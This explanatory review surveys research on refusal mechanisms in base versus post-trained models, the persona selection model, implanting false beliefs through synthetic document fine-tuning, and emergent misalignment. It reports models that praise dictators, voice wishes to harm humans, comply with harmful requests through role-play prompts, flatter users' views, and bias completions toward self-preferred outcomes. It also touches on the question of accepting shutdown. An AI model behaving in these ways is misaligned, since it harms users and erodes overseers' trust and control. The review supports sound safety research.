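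Kissane and colleagues added a refusal direction, taken from either the base model or the chat model, to the base models' activations. The base models then refused over 88% of harmful requests, but they also refused harmless ones. Removing the direction from the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B almost eliminated their refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism that already existed in these two models. Arditi and colleagues had reached a similar view after finding that harmful requests activate the refusal direction about as strongly in base models as in chat models.

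Du and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, from the base model to the models trained from it, and it mostly failed. The table shows how often versions of Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful requests.

| Version | Unchanged | Own direction removed | Base model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 17% | 17% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Final assistant | 98% | 1% | 95% |

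The base model's direction had almost no effect on the final assistant's refusals. Du and colleagues also found limited transfer from base to chat in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models in which Kissane and colleagues had moved a direction from chat to base. The results are compatible if post-training adds to the old mechanism, so that the old direction no longer controls all of the refusal behaviour.

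The failure with Llama may also have a simpler explanation. Its base model rarely refuses, so the direction that separates its activations on harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect their subject matter. Removing that direction barely changed even the base model's own refusals. By contrast, the direction that separates true from false statements was very similar before and after post-training, so post-training seems to have changed refusal more than the model's representation of truth.

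### Models from before ChatGPT

A recent base model might refuse because its pretraining data includes answers from ChatGPT, since text written by chatbots, including their refusals, has spread across the web since late 2022. Developers also filter pretraining data and add instruction data to it. A commenter on Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had removed unsafe text from its pretraining data, and that Qwen2's developers had included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise interprets refusals by pretrained Qwen models as a sign of some earlier alignment training.

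To test whether models learn to refuse only from ChatGPT's answers in their pretraining data, Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predate ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a model can learn to refuse without having seen those answers.

But the base model's refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, were long and moralizing. Adding the base model's own direction often produced what the researchers call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand or can't help. Removing that direction did not stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, removing the chat model's direction stopped the refusals, but removing the base model's did not.

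This suggests that chat training changed the mechanism more in LLaMA 1 than in the newer models. Chatbot text in the newer models' pretraining data could explain the difference. But LLaMA 1 is also less capable and sometimes only repeated the request, and one older model is not enough to separate these causes.

### It depends on who is speaking

A base model continues whatever text it is given, so its answer depends on who seems to be speaking. A character labelled "Assistant" will probably decline to help break into a neighbour's email account, while one in a hackers' forum probably won't. One commenter on the post similarly noted that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

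In a follow-up test in the same discussion, Pythia 12B, whose training data also predate ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt simply labelled the two speakers as user and assistant. It refused 100% when the prompt began by describing a conversation with a helpful and polite AI assistant, though many of these refusals were incompetent.

This makes retention hard to measure. Suppose safety training raises a model's refusal rate to 98%, and later training lowers it to 60%. If the base model's refusal rate was 13%, the model has kept 55% of the increase. If it was 48%, the model has kept 24%. If the base model already refuses every request under the chosen prompt, safety training has not raised the rate, and the formula for retention doesn't make sense. Anyone claiming that refusal contradicts pretraining therefore needs to specify the prompt and the character as well as the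 model.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains AI assistants in general in terms of such characters. A model that predicts text well has to predict what different people would say, so in pretraining it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. According to this account, Anthropic's Claude behaves as it does largely because of the traits the network has learned to attribute to the Assistant.

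Some of the evidence comes from how models generalize. In one case of emergent misalignment, training a model to write insecure code made it express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who slips flaws into another person's code is more likely to be malicious, so the examples shift the model towards a malicious character. Training on the same code doesn't have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then consistent with being helpful.

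Researchers have also found that one feature in GPT-4o becomes more active after the model is trained in a way that causes emergent misalignment. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Claude has described itself in ways that make more sense for a human character. For example, while running a vending business, one version told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

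Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. The network might be a neutral simulator, with all goal-directed behaviour coming from the characters it simulates, or it might have goals of its own and merely play the Assistant. They also consider possibilities between these extremes, such as a simple mechanism that switches between characters to achieve something that no single character wants. They expect that much more post-training could make the account less accurate, although they saw no sign of this during 2025.

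Two of their observations suggest that post-training does more than choose a character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model likes and a harmful one. In one example, the model 88% of the time completed the message with the outcome that assigned it the task it liked, and 1% of the time with the other outcome. Its base model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. The post-trained model's preferences therefore affected text that was supposed to come from the user, not the Assistant. The post-trained model also changed the subject every time it had to continue a document that began as instructions for making a biological weapon.

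Most internal features carry over from base models to post-trained ones, but a small fraction appear only after post-training, and these often relate to refusal. Along with Du and colleagues' results, this suggests that refusal depends more on mechanisms that post-training adds than most of the Assistant's behaviour does, even though base models sometimes refuse.

### An Assistant Axis in base models

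If post-training selects a character that already exists, researchers should be able to find traces of that character in the base model. To look for them, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) asked three post-trained models to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the models' normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The consultant and reviewer roles lie near the Assistant's end, and the ghost and bard roles lie near the other.

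To see what this direction represents before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". With the direction added, the completions described supportive or professional work, such as a therapist's or consultant's, more often and a religious purpose less often. They conclude that the Assistant is based mainly on helpful human characters, and that post-training later adds other associations, including being an AI.

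Anthropic reports that the axes extracted from base and post-trained models also looked very similar. For Gemma, at least, Lu and colleagues extracted the base model's axis by having it process answers that the post-trained model had written. Some of the similarity could therefore come from the text itself, which weakens the evidence.

A prompt can also easily move a model along the axis, away from the Assistant character. The models gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of a set of harmful questions, but the rate rose to between 65% and 89% when a prompt first told them to play a character likely to comply. Models that had moved farther from the Assistant's end of the axis answered later harmful questions more often, although the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The role itself also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even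 though the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant. Keeping the activations within their usual range on the axis reduced harmful answers to these role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

### What this implies about fragility

If the persona selection model is right, a trained behaviour should last when it fits the rest of the Assistant's character, because the other traits support it. This is an implication of the model, which is not itself a theory of how long trained behaviours last. Conscientious human professionals refuse to help with crimes, so refusal should be common within a character like theirs and therefore fairly durable, even if it is rare across the base model's characters as a whole.

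It also suggests that the effect of later training depends on what the data imply about the speaker. A few examples of malicious behaviour could do a lot of damage, while thousands of mathematics solutions should do little. The first prediction fits the evidence well, but the second is harder to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' finding that training on dialogue summaries raised a model's harmful rate to over 20%, since summarizing a conversation gives little reason to think the speaker would help with harmful requests.

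Bach and colleagues found that harmless examples with short answers did the most damage to safety. A defender could reply that terse answers suggest a mechanical tool instead of a thoughtful assistant, but an explanation that lets us choose the implied character after seeing the result can fit almost any result. A fairer test would have people rate in advance what each dataset suggests about its writer's scruples, then check whether those ratings predict the loss of safety better than answer length does.

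### Does post-training make models less human-like?

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that post-trained models behave less like people than base models do. They collected about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability each model gave to those responses. The finding bears on the idea that the Assistant is a human-like character drawn from pretraining, which might lead one to expect post-trained models to behave much like people.

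Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Their average advantage was 0.11 standard deviations over models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 over models trained to reason, which are small effects by the usual conventions. But the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved at predicting people. Post-trained models give less varied answers, but further analysis indicated that this could not be the only cause of the gap.

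This is evidence against the idea that post-training changes very little. It is weaker evidence against persona selection, because selecting one character should make a model worse at predicting everyone else. The gaps were largest in reasoning and the psychology of language. An expert character could explain the gap in reasoning, since a careful expert avoids many of the errors that participants make, but it seems a less obvious explanation for the gap in the psychology of language.

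Binz and colleagues also told the models each participant's age, nationality and other characteristics. This barely improved predictions, even for base models. So although base models can write in the voice of many characters, a short description does little to help them predict what a particular person will do.

### Which behaviours agree with the prior?

The table compares refusal with several other behaviours that developers want from an assistant, using measured rates where the studies discussed here provide them.

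| Desired behaviour | Base models | After post-training | Agrees with the prior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 13% to about 50% with a plain prompt | 90% to 99% | Partly, depending on the prompt |
| Disagreeing with a user's stated opinion | About 28% | 7% to 8% | No |
| Keeping a correct answer when a user simply objects | Usually | Less often | Mostly |
| Saying that it is an AI | No rate found | No rate found | Unknown; probably not in older models |
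| Admitting uncertainty | No rate found for saying "I don't know" | More confident in its answers | Unknown |
| Accepting shutdown | No rate found | No rate found | Unknown |

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three families of open models through training. The user described their background and beliefs, then asked the model to choose between two positions. Base models sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time, and the final models did so 92% to 94% of the time. Answering independently of the user's opinion therefore goes against the base models' tendency, and post-training made it rarer. If later training pulled these models back towards their base versions, they would refuse fewer harmful requests but also side with users less often. Measuring both behaviours after the same fine-tuning on harmless data would be an easy way to test for this elasticity.

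Two studies found base models more likely than post-trained models to stand by what they had said, though some of this firmness may just be repetition. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, asked models multiple-choice questions and then told them that their answers didn't seem right, without giving a reason. The three base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base version did, even when both had been equally sure. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, also found base models more consistent in debates, but noted that they tend to repeat the same output from one turn to the next.

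Yang and colleagues got the opposite result with a different test, which used open-ended questions and a series of increasingly elaborate rebuttals, some with citations. Their base models abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time, compared with 43% to 68% for the final models. A base model may have no particular tendency to give in to an objection but still adopt the conclusion of a persuasive text. Yao and colleagues found something similar when the wrong claim came before the question. Every base model they tested shifted towards the claim, generally more when it came from a professor than from a stranger known to be unreliable.

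The closest measurement of uncertainty is the probability a model gives to its most likely answer. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied that answer's lead over the runner-up by between two and twenty, while accuracy on most of the tests changed by only a few points. A base model's probabilities therefore show more uncertainty than those of its trained version. They don't show whether it would also say that it doesn't know, which probably depends on whether it is continuing an exam paper or a conversation between friends.

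Claiming to be an AI probably went against the prior in older models, because nearly all the speakers in their training text were human. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that models still learn to identify as an AI mainly in post-training. This may be changing as more chatbot text enters pretraining data, and Kissane and colleagues included "As an AI" among the phrases they counted as refusals.

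Accepting shutdown may be the safety behaviour that most clearly conflicts with pretraining, but the evidence is indirect. Marks and colleagues list comfort with being turned off among the traits that rarely appear in fiction, and recommend adding stories to the training data about AIs that have these traits. To measure how often a base model depicts an AI accepting shutdown, researchers would have to write the opening of a scene in which someone is about to switch one off, and the result would depend heavily on whether that opening resembled a science-fiction thriller or a maintenance log.

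## Are trained changes weaker when they conflict more with prior knowledge?

Refusal and accepting shutdown differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the pretraining prior. Factual claims are easier to rank by how much they conflict with that prior. Researchers can write false claims that range from believable to absurd, teach each one to a separate copy of the same model, and test how firmly each copy holds it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 claims. The models held the absurd claims less firmly, but the researchers tested this mostly by questioning and arguing with the models, without any further training.

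### Teaching a model something false

Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on documents that treat a false claim as established. It starts from several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true, including evidence for it and its consequences. A language model then writes news articles, academic papers, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and revises each one. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents, averaging about 500 tokens each, and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages help stop the model from mentioning the claim where it is irrelevant.

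| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

A model's training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so it contains nothing that contradicts a false account of later events. False claims about earlier events contradict some news reports in the text. Subtle false claims contradict specialist knowledge, and egregious ones contradict basic science, history or common practice.

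Belief depth is the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues measure it partly by whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also test whether the model still holds to the claim when they tell it that it has just been trained on something false, ask it to find the errors in a text that states the claim, or have a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they examine the model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones.

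Challenging the models exposes a difference that ordinary questions miss. Models trained on the documents mostly kept a claim under pressure, while models that only saw it in the prompt often abandoned it, even though they had also used it in related tasks.

### Where the absurd claims held and where they collapsed

Even egregious claims could affect a surprisingly wide range of answers. The copy taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Another copy was taught that programmers often write "ignore below" comments and that most code reviewers obey them. About 80% of its answers to open-ended questions agreed with this claim. The claim is graded egregious even though it breaks no law of nature, so the grade covers quite different degrees of absurdity.

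Slocum and colleagues found that extra reasoning did not consistently weaken a model's belief in false claims it had been trained on, however plausible the claims were. They taught six such claims, two of them egregious, to Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They then encouraged it to look for contradictions and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the true and false versions of a claim while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, usually to the true version for egregious claims and to the false version for more plausible ones.

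Models were much less likely to accept egregious claims when the test showed them the error. The copy that used the inverse cube law in physics problems could recognize the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. When Slocum and colleagues showed models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely to be real, the models seldom chose the false one for egregious claims. A warning at the top of every training document, saying that the document was synthetic and false, also weakened belief in egregious claims. It barely affected the other grades, although the model could easily spot the warning when asked whether to trust the documents.

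A standard probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted claims as true, except the most egregious. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues taught 20 false and 20 true claims to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 topics they had not taught, then trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified the subtle and egregious claims as false. They failed to identify three of the five false claims about events before the cutoff and all of those about events after it.

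Subtle claims therefore tended to survive debate, but the model still represented them differently from genuine knowledge. That difference may not mean that the model disbelieved them. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have relied partly on this.

### How well plausibility predicts belief

The four grades are rough, so Slocum and colleagues also measured how plausible each claim was to the model before training the model on it. The model's own ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted the results fairly weakly. A better predictor was the average log probability the model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions with one true and one false answer. This accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests.

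The relationship is strong, but it is based on how much a model believes a claim after training, which includes whatever it believed before. The original model often favoured the false accounts of events after its cutoff. The researchers had mostly picked surprising real events and written versions in which they did not happen, so the false version was more likely. These claims could score well even if the training had no effect, so retention would be a better measure than the final rates.

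The models also learned some claims better than others. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, models agreed at high rates with the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff, but agreement with egregious claims kept rising with more documents. Document variety also mattered more for egregious claims. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the same number of updates, agreement with the claim about code comments fell from 80% to 50%, while agreement with more plausible claims hardly fell.

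The egregious claims could therefore have been weaker under challenge partly because the models had not fully learned them. A fairer test would be to train the models until they agreed with every claim equally often in ordinary questions, and then start the debate.

The way the researchers taught a claim also affected its depth. When they used more kinds of document but kept the total at 40,000, the model's answers to direct questions changed little, but it used the claim much better in indirect ones. In another experiment, they trained the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that a claim was true. After they removed the instructions, the model no longer treated the claim as true, whatever its grade. The claims were just as plausible as before, so this result favours the view that the teaching method matters, at least for depth.

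### A low prior does not prevent change

*What happens when you train models on false facts* suggests that conflict with prior knowledge may make a change easier to produce, not harder. One might expect the reverse if such conflict made changes fragile. Its author trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on three egregious claims, then used a probe to score related statements. For example, after training on documents about a newly discovered dwarf planet, a model should treat it as more likely that schools have updated their science curricula.

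Statements that should have become more credible rose most when their starting scores were low (the rank correlation between starting score and change averaged −0.67). Their negations fell most when their starting scores were high (an average correlation of −0.39). Strong prior confidence in a belief did not prevent training on related material from changing it.

Some of this pattern arises because a statement that starts with a low score has more room to rise. The training also damaged the models' general ability to separate truth from falsehood. In the larger model, the gap between the probe's average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on mathematics problems instead shrank it to 0.75. Such damage pulls extreme scores towards the middle, but it is probably not the full explanation, because unrelated statements showed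 no such trend.

We can learn little about the prior from the scores for the three claims themselves. In the larger model, the score for the claim about baking cakes rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while the score for a claim that arithmetic gives different results in different places rose from 0.40 to 0.94. But the arithmetic claim had twice as many training documents. A starting score of 0.40 for such an absurd claim also suggests that the probe is a poor guide to plausibility.

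### A successor with the same four grades

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid training a separate model for every claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim in a special tag before each document, so that the model would learn to believe any claim in the tag. They counted a success only if the model acted on a new claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

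Egregious claims again held up poorly when a user pushed back, but so did claims about events after the cutoff, which conflict least with what the model knows. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model knew nothing about these events, so it attributed them to the prompt. A lack of supporting knowledge can therefore weaken a claim, as conflicting knowledge can.

Sutradhar and Roger did train the model further afterwards, with reinforcement learning. But this training rewarded the model for acting on the false claim without mentioning the tag. That strengthened the behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether the behaviour would last through training that didn't target it.

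They also compared their models with ones taught a single claim through documents, and found that the single-claim models had become worse at telling real entities from fictional ones. Part of a model's apparent belief in a claim may therefore be general credulity. If so, later training could lower the measured belief by making the model less credulous, even if the model has no specific tendency to return to the original fact.

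### What carries over to safety behaviours

The main limitation of these experiments as evidence about erosion is that debate does not change a model's weights, while later training does. A model that gives up a claim during an argument will usually assert it again in a new conversation. How well a claim holds up in debate might therefore not predict whether it survives later training. Slocum and colleagues did not test whether it does.

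False facts and safety behaviours also conflict with pretraining in different ways. An inverse cube law of gravity is incompatible with the orbits of the planets and much else that the model has learned, so someone arguing against it has many facts to use. Declining to explain how to get into a neighbour's email account may be unusual for a base model, but it conflicts only with a habit, not with any fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that a belief's consistency across contexts depends mostly on what it is about, and less on how the model acquired it. If so, egregiously false claims may be brittle because they are easy to refute, and a rare but harmless habit would not share that weakness.

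There are also reasons to take the analogy seriously. According to *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, language models have a collection of tendencies to act as if something were true, rather than crisp beliefs that researchers can look up. On that view, implanting a fact is a way of training behaviour. Slocum and colleagues also got similar results with conversations instead of documents, provided that they trained the model on both the user's and the assistant's words.

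Training on conversations may generalise differently from training on documents. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compared models trained on politically liberal or conservative conversations with models trained on documents about subjects such as factory farming and the gig economy. The conversations influenced what the models did in a later task. The documents changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions, but not behaviour in later tasks. Results about facts implanted through documents may therefore not apply to refusal, which developers usually teach through example conversations.

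Slocum and colleagues started with a model that was already an assistant, so the probabilities they measured also reflect its post-training, even though its knowledge of gravity presumably came from pretraining. For refusal, the measurement would have to use the base model.

### The missing experiment

A more conclusive experiment would use the same graded design with behaviours instead of facts, then apply identical later training. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* takes a step in that direction by using documents and then example conversations to teach traits to Gemini 3 Flash. It aimed to test how well the traits carry over to unfamiliar situations, and the conversations were effective in helping them do so. To study erosion, researchers would also need to choose traits with a range of base rates and track them through further training.

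Researchers would also need to separate how rare a behaviour is from how much it contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. A base model almost never calls every user "captain" or insists that the Berlin Wall never existed, but only the second contradicts anything it has learned, and it contradicts a great deal. They could teach models both behaviours until the two appeared equally often, then train the models on harmless data unrelated to either. They could do the same with facts, pairing the inverse cube law with a wrong founding date for an obscure village. A model might assign the date just as low a probability, but would probably have learned little that contradicts it.

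If elasticity is right, both rare behaviours should fade faster than a common one that started at the same strength. If only the Berlin Wall claim faded faster, the fragility would come from contradiction, and we could infer little about refusal from the weakness of egregious facts. If rarity and contradiction made no difference, the content of the later data or how the researchers taught each behaviour would be a more likely explanation.

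A cheaper first step would use the models that Slocum and colleagues have already made. Researchers could give all 24 copies the same further training on ordinary instructions, repeat the original questions, and compare what share of each trained belief remained. They would need to include versions trained on different numbers of documents to compare absurd and plausible claims that the models had learned equally well.

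## Does fine-tuning bring the base model back?

If a safety behaviour erodes because the model falls back to what it learned in pretraining, the damaged model should resemble its base model. A higher rate of harmful answers is not enough to show this, because two other kinds of damage would also raise it. Later training might suppress the safe behaviour, so that the mechanism behind it remains in the network but no longer controls the answer. Or it might teach the model harmful behaviour that neither the base model nor the assistant showed.

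Emergent misalignment is a useful test case because the bad behaviour appears on questions that the later training never covered. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

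### The case for erosion

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier alignment, so the base model's behaviour returns and nothing new emerges. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the assistant, and the assistant after training on insecure code.

In one measurement, the base model and the fine-tuned model gave similar probabilities to an answer expressing a wish to kill humans who are dangerous to the model. The assistant gave that answer a much lower probability. After the words "I wish I could", the assistant strongly favoured continuations such as "help", while the other two spread their predictions over more words, including "control" and "erase".

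Giordani also measured where the fine-tuned model's activations fell, at each layer, along the line from the assistant's average activation to the base model's. They stayed near the assistant's end in the early layers and moved towards the base model's end from about layer 30.

Results on other texts make the resemblance weaker evidence. The table gives the log probability of whole answers, averaged over 400 examples of each kind. Values closer to zero mean the model gave the text a higher probability.

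| Text | Base model | Assistant | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | −95 | −124 | −82 |
| True answers (TruthfulQA) | −43 | −77 | −34 |
| Harmful answers | −171 | −235 | −165 |
| Answers to toxic requests | −627 | −712 | −636 |

The fine-tuned model assigned about the same probability to harmful answers as the base model did, but it also assigned more probability to harmless and truthful answers than it had before fine-tuning. Giordani takes this as a sign that the erosion is general. A simpler explanation is that an assistant model puts most of its probability on its own wording and little on text in other styles, and training on outside text makes its predictions less certain. Across nine datasets, fine-tuning moved the model's average uncertainty only 25% to 44% of the way from the assistant's level to the base model's.

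The activation measure has a similar weakness. It only tracks movement along one line, so a model that moved far in another direction could look as if it had simply gone partway back. The pattern was also much the same on harmless text.

Giordani's other evidence comes from comparing the original insecure-code dataset with a control dataset where users request the same code for a security course. Training on the control data mostly avoids broad misalignment, and the two datasets produce opposing gradients. But the calculation first subtracts the average over both datasets, which tends to make two groups of equal size point in opposite directions. Nadaf measured the first training update on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without subtracting the average. Both datasets pushed the model towards misaligned answers, and the original pushed only about 7% harder.

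### The same average, different answers

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the answers that the same three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave to 24 questions. A judge scored each answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). The table shows the scores for five of the questions and the average over all 24.

| Subject of the question | Base model | Assistant | After insecure code |
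|---|---|---|---|
| Having had enough of a husband | 67.9 | 99.1 | 93.7 |
| Gender roles | 77.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Making money quickly | 86.6 | 97.1 | 79.8 |
| Being granted a wish | 89.8 | 100.0 | 77.8 |
| Feeling bored | 97.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Average of all 24 | 91.2 | 99.7 | 92.9 |

The fine-tuned model differed from the base model on individual questions, even though its averages had almost returned to the base model's. On the two subjects where the base model did worst, the fine-tuned model stayed nearly as harmless as the assistant. It also gave more harmful answers than the base model about wishes and boredom, which reversion alone can't explain.

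The researchers found a weak relationship between the base model's scores and the fine-tuned model's on larger sets of questions. The correlation averaged about 0.30 across several narrow datasets, so the base model's scores accounted for roughly 9% of the variation between questions. The true relationship could be stronger, because base models do not follow instructions well and needed a different prompt format.

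Fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can also differ a lot in which behaviours have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where they measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and toxic content, in eight models trained on 13 datasets. They add that each explanation of emergent misalignment is based on a different mix of models and data, so the existing results can't show which is right.

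### Misalignment with less alignment to lose

If emergent misalignment were only erosion, a model without post-training should not show it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on secure or insecure code and then had them complete 240 unfinished sentences, a task that suits both base models and assistants. A judge scored the completions from 0 to 10.

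The assistant DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 points lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code in one run, and 4.4 points lower in another. For its base version, the gaps were 1.3 and 2.3 points, and only the second was statistically significant. Another base model, Qwen3-30B, also showed a significant gap in one of two runs. The base models had no post-training to lose, so they probably learned something from the insecure code. But the evidence is thin, and only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both runs.

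DeepSeek's assistant changed about twice as much as its base version did, so the change could include some erosion. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models which started out more aligned degraded more (a correlation of −0.60 between initial alignment and the change), which they interpret as erosion. But a more aligned model has more alignment to lose, and they acknowledge that some models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

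*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports a similar test at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. This version scored 7% for misalignment at first, because of a few narrow problems. After supervised training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version, so the loss of refusal training can't be the main cause of the misalignment. But it had still learned to be a helpful assistant, so the test doesn't rule out the erosion of that broader character. Alignment pretraining, which puts examples of well-behaved AI into the base model's own training text, has not prevented emergent misalignment.

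### A new character or a damaged one?

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features that are easier to interpret. Of the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment, the most influential corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Reasoning models trained to give bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning. These results fit the persona selection model.

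Training on bad advice weakens other features, which can be used to test the erosion account. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes one that is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model. But many of the features that reduced misalignment when restored caused little of it when suppressed in the original model. Losing part of the assistant's character therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a model misaligned, and something else has to become active.

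*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports the same combination in four other open models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and deception, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity.

Nadaf tested whether a bad character exists in the model before harmful training starts. The model read the same response twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions, which overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the reckless-versus-cautious directions to the model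 before any fine-tuning raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses something already present. It doesn't show that pretraining put it there, because Nadaf extracted the directions from a model already trained as an assistant. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have avoided broad misalignment because it learned much less from the data. All the measurements come from one model.

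The resulting character is not always coherent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some models gave harmful answers while still describing themselves as aligned. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. The share of GPT-4o's answers at the two ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. The models also became less consistent when answering the same question repeatedly as the same person, though much of this also occurred after fine-tuning on secure code.

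Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful fine-tuning changes which character a model plays and also damages its ability to represent different characters. A test of general knowledge showed no clear loss, so the damage did not affect all abilities equally. They did not compare the fine-tuned models with their pretrained base versions, so we can't tell from their results whether harmful fine-tuning makes a model more like its base version.

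### Why a narrow lesson becomes a broad one

If fine-tuning teaches something new, we still need to explain why examples from one subject change behaviour on so many others. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misalignment confined to one subject, and more stable once learned. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model has to learn both to give bad advice and to limit it to medicine. A model that can already simulate malicious or careless people may need a smaller change to give bad advice about everything.

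The OpenAI team's reinforcement learning experiments support this idea. Rewarding bad answers produced broad misalignment, even though a score for each answer carries much less information than a full example of bad advice. The team concludes that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but stayed better aligned elsewhere. On sets of at least 200 questions, the largest such advantage in alignment was only two to five points out of 100.

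A model may still learn the narrow task before it becomes broadly misaligned. In the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before it appeared. Stopping training at that point avoided the misalignment. The financial-advice models, by contrast, generally became more harmful as their training loss fell. The two findings are compatible if a model's skill levels off while its loss keeps falling, and the broad misalignment comes mostly from this later training.

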